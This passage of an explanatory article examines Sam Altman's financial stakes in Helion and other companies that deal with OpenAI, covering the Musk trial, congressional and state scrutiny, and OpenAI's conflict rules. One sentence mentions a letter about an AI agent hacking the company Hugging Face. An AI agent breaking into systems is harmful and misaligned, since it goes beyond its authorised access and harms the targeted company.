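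Altman's promise when he left Helion's board was broader, covering negotiations as well as the final decision. He may have followed that standard with Helion all along, and he did not admit in his testimony to negotiating either agreement. But even that promise would let him propose a deal and argue for it inside OpenAI.

A reasonable defense of this is that a chief executive who knows a promising supplier should probably mention it. US company law also generally permits a deal with an executive's other business if directors who know the relevant facts and have no stake in the deal approve it. Altman's 2021 investment in Helion was public, so OpenAI's directors almost certainly knew about it.

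The defense also depends on who decides in Altman's place. Brockman also backs Helion, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026), and he owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Brockman helped decide for OpenAI, Altman's recusal still left the decision partly to someone with an interest in it.

### The proposal to invest $500 million

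The Journal's April article, by Berber Jin and Kate Clark, alleged that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The funding round was expected to reach $1 billion and would value Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. According to Business Today, Helion was running low on cash at the time and was late in demonstrating the breakthrough it had promised.

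Altman testified that he owned roughly a third of Helion. At a $35 billion valuation, a third would have been worth about $11.7 billion, or about $10 billion more than the $1.65 billion at which the court documents valued his stake. A third may be slightly too high, since $1.65 billion is 31% of Helion's $5.4 billion valuation. Issuing $1 billion of new shares at the $35 billion valuation would also have shrunk his share of the company, but by only about 3%. With both corrections, his gain would still have been close to $9 billion, about eighteen times what OpenAI would have invested.

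That gain would have existed only on paper until he sold shares. But Altman has used start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan and spent the borrowed money on further investments. If his Helion shares were part of that collateral, a higher valuation could have let him borrow more without selling any.

The Journal reported that Altman stayed out of formal decisions on Helion, but his pressing for the investment made some employees uneasy. Staff who reviewed it doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided an internal discussion channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

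OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, which is good evidence that its staff and directors could refuse something the chief executive wanted and stood to gain from. But OpenAI took the right to buy up to 50 GW, and Helion then cited that contract to prospective investors. OpenAI could therefore help raise the value of Altman's shares without buying any.

Altman also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank had a reason to stay on good terms with Altman, but recusal at OpenAI would not have covered his request, because OpenAI was not a party to SoftBank's investment in Helion.

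Without OpenAI, Helion first cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a $15 billion valuation. In June 2026 it raised $465 million at $15.5 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital, a firm Business Today describes as closely associated with Altman. Helion raised another $35 million in September. At a $15.5 billion valuation, a one-third stake would be worth about $5.2 billion before dilution, roughly three times the value of Altman's stake at the end of 2025.

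It is hard to tell how much of this increase came from the OpenAI contract, because Helion had also reported a record plasma temperature in February and investors were eager to back companies that might power data centers. Altman's departure from the board did not reduce his share of the increase.

Besides Helion, Altman suggested that OpenAI make a deal with Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office had invested. In the summer of 2025 he approached the company and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. People close to OpenAI later said those talks were no longer active.

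### Nine companies and a verdict about timing

Molo also presented the list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, which did not include Oklo. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest was Helion at $1.7 billion in Reuters' rounded figures, followed by the payments company Stripe at $633 million and Retro Biosciences, which works on aging, at $258 million. Reddit was also on the list, but Altman had sold his stake by then. The other five were the chip maker Cerebras, the software companies Lattice and Software Applications, the device maker Humane and the drug developer Formation Bio.

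The total is a poor measure of how serious each conflict was. Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, but Altman's stake was worth only $3.2 million, a tiny share of the company, so the deal may have mattered little to him. He owned about a third of Helion, however, and having OpenAI as a customer could transform that company's prospects.

Musk's lawyers used these dealings to attack Altman's credibility. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

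The trial ended on 18 May. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his case. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman of self-dealing nor supports the charge, though the testimony and the list of holdings are now public. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

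### The House committee's letter

Four days before Altman testified, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to him. The committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments artificially inflate the valuations of start-ups and other companies, including those in which an executive or director of the nonprofit has an interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a charitable foundation still controls it.

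Comer asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another official who oversees the audit committee that reviews conflicts of interest. He also requested all documents since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's conflict rules for directors and officers. He set a deadline of 22 May. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that he had demanded testimony from Altman, but the letter contains no such demand.

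Comer relied on the Journal's article for his information about Helion. He cited the $500 million proposal and the employees' unease but did not mention that OpenAI had turned the proposal down. If OpenAI had accepted, the deal would have been a clear example of what he was investigating. His concern applies better to the power contract, which may have raised Helion's valuation without any investment by OpenAI.

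The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) still described the congressional inquiry as active in mid-2026. The committee does not appear to have published any findings or reply from OpenAI since then.

### The attorneys general and other critics

On 12 May, the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings. They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings with special care before the company sold shares to the public. The letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Early reports, including The Decoder's, counted six attorneys general.

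According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), the attorneys general argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the company joined the large pooled funds in which states invest. The pension funds would then bear part of the loss if OpenAI overpaid a company that Altman owned. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to disclose its conflicts of interest and its transactions with executives, and warned that failing to do so would expose it to investigation.

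The SEC declined to comment. According to Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, Republican attorneys general from 15 states wrote to Altman himself in August, but their letter concerned an AI agent's hacking of the company Hugging Face.

Several of these critics had interests of their own. Musk founded xAI, a rival AI company that later became part of his company SpaceX, and OpenAI argued that his lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Altman attributed the lawsuit to jealousy. Comer and the attorneys general are elected Republicans who took up the issue during a widely covered trial.

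Concern about the conflicts extended beyond Republicans and competitors. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, said in a Fortune opinion piece (2026) that it had also asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks. The central facts about Helion do not depend on the critics' motives, because Altman confirmed the size of his stake and the 2024 agreement under oath.

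Helion is seeking up to $175 million in federal support for semiconductor work under a proposal that would give the government a minority stake, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026). The government would then share in any increase in Helion's value, alongside Altman.

### OpenAI's conflict rules

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later. Some directors who voted to remove him felt they knew too little about his investments to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Former directors testified at the trial that they removed him because of a pattern of behavior involving his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

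A new OpenAI board tightened the conflict rules and set up the audit committee that Comer asked about. OpenAI has never published the details of those rules, and the committee's findings remain private, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* in the Los Angeles Times. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the committee reviewed either Helion agreement, or whether OpenAI's rules define recusal as narrowly as Altman did in court. Oklo had to publish its policy on dealings with insiders because it was a listed company.

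Bret Taylor, who became chairman of OpenAI after the dismissal, told the court that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself from the Helion discussions. Taylor is well placed to know what Altman tells the board, and his account may be accurate. But he is also defending his own board's process, and outside investors cannot examine what Altman tells directors in private.

Helion's spokesperson offered the same defense, telling GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from "a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI" and had left the board so that the companies could explore partnerships. By then the companies had made two agreements, the first of them two years before he left.

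Going public would generally require OpenAI to disclose about three years of dealings with insiders, of the same kinds that Oklo reports in its proxy statements. That would probably cover the Helion agreements, but not necessarily an investment that OpenAI rejected. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has filed its offering documents confidentially, which lets the SEC review them before they become public. OpenAI has since moved the offering to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), so investors may have to wait until then to read OpenAI's own description of its dealings with Helion.
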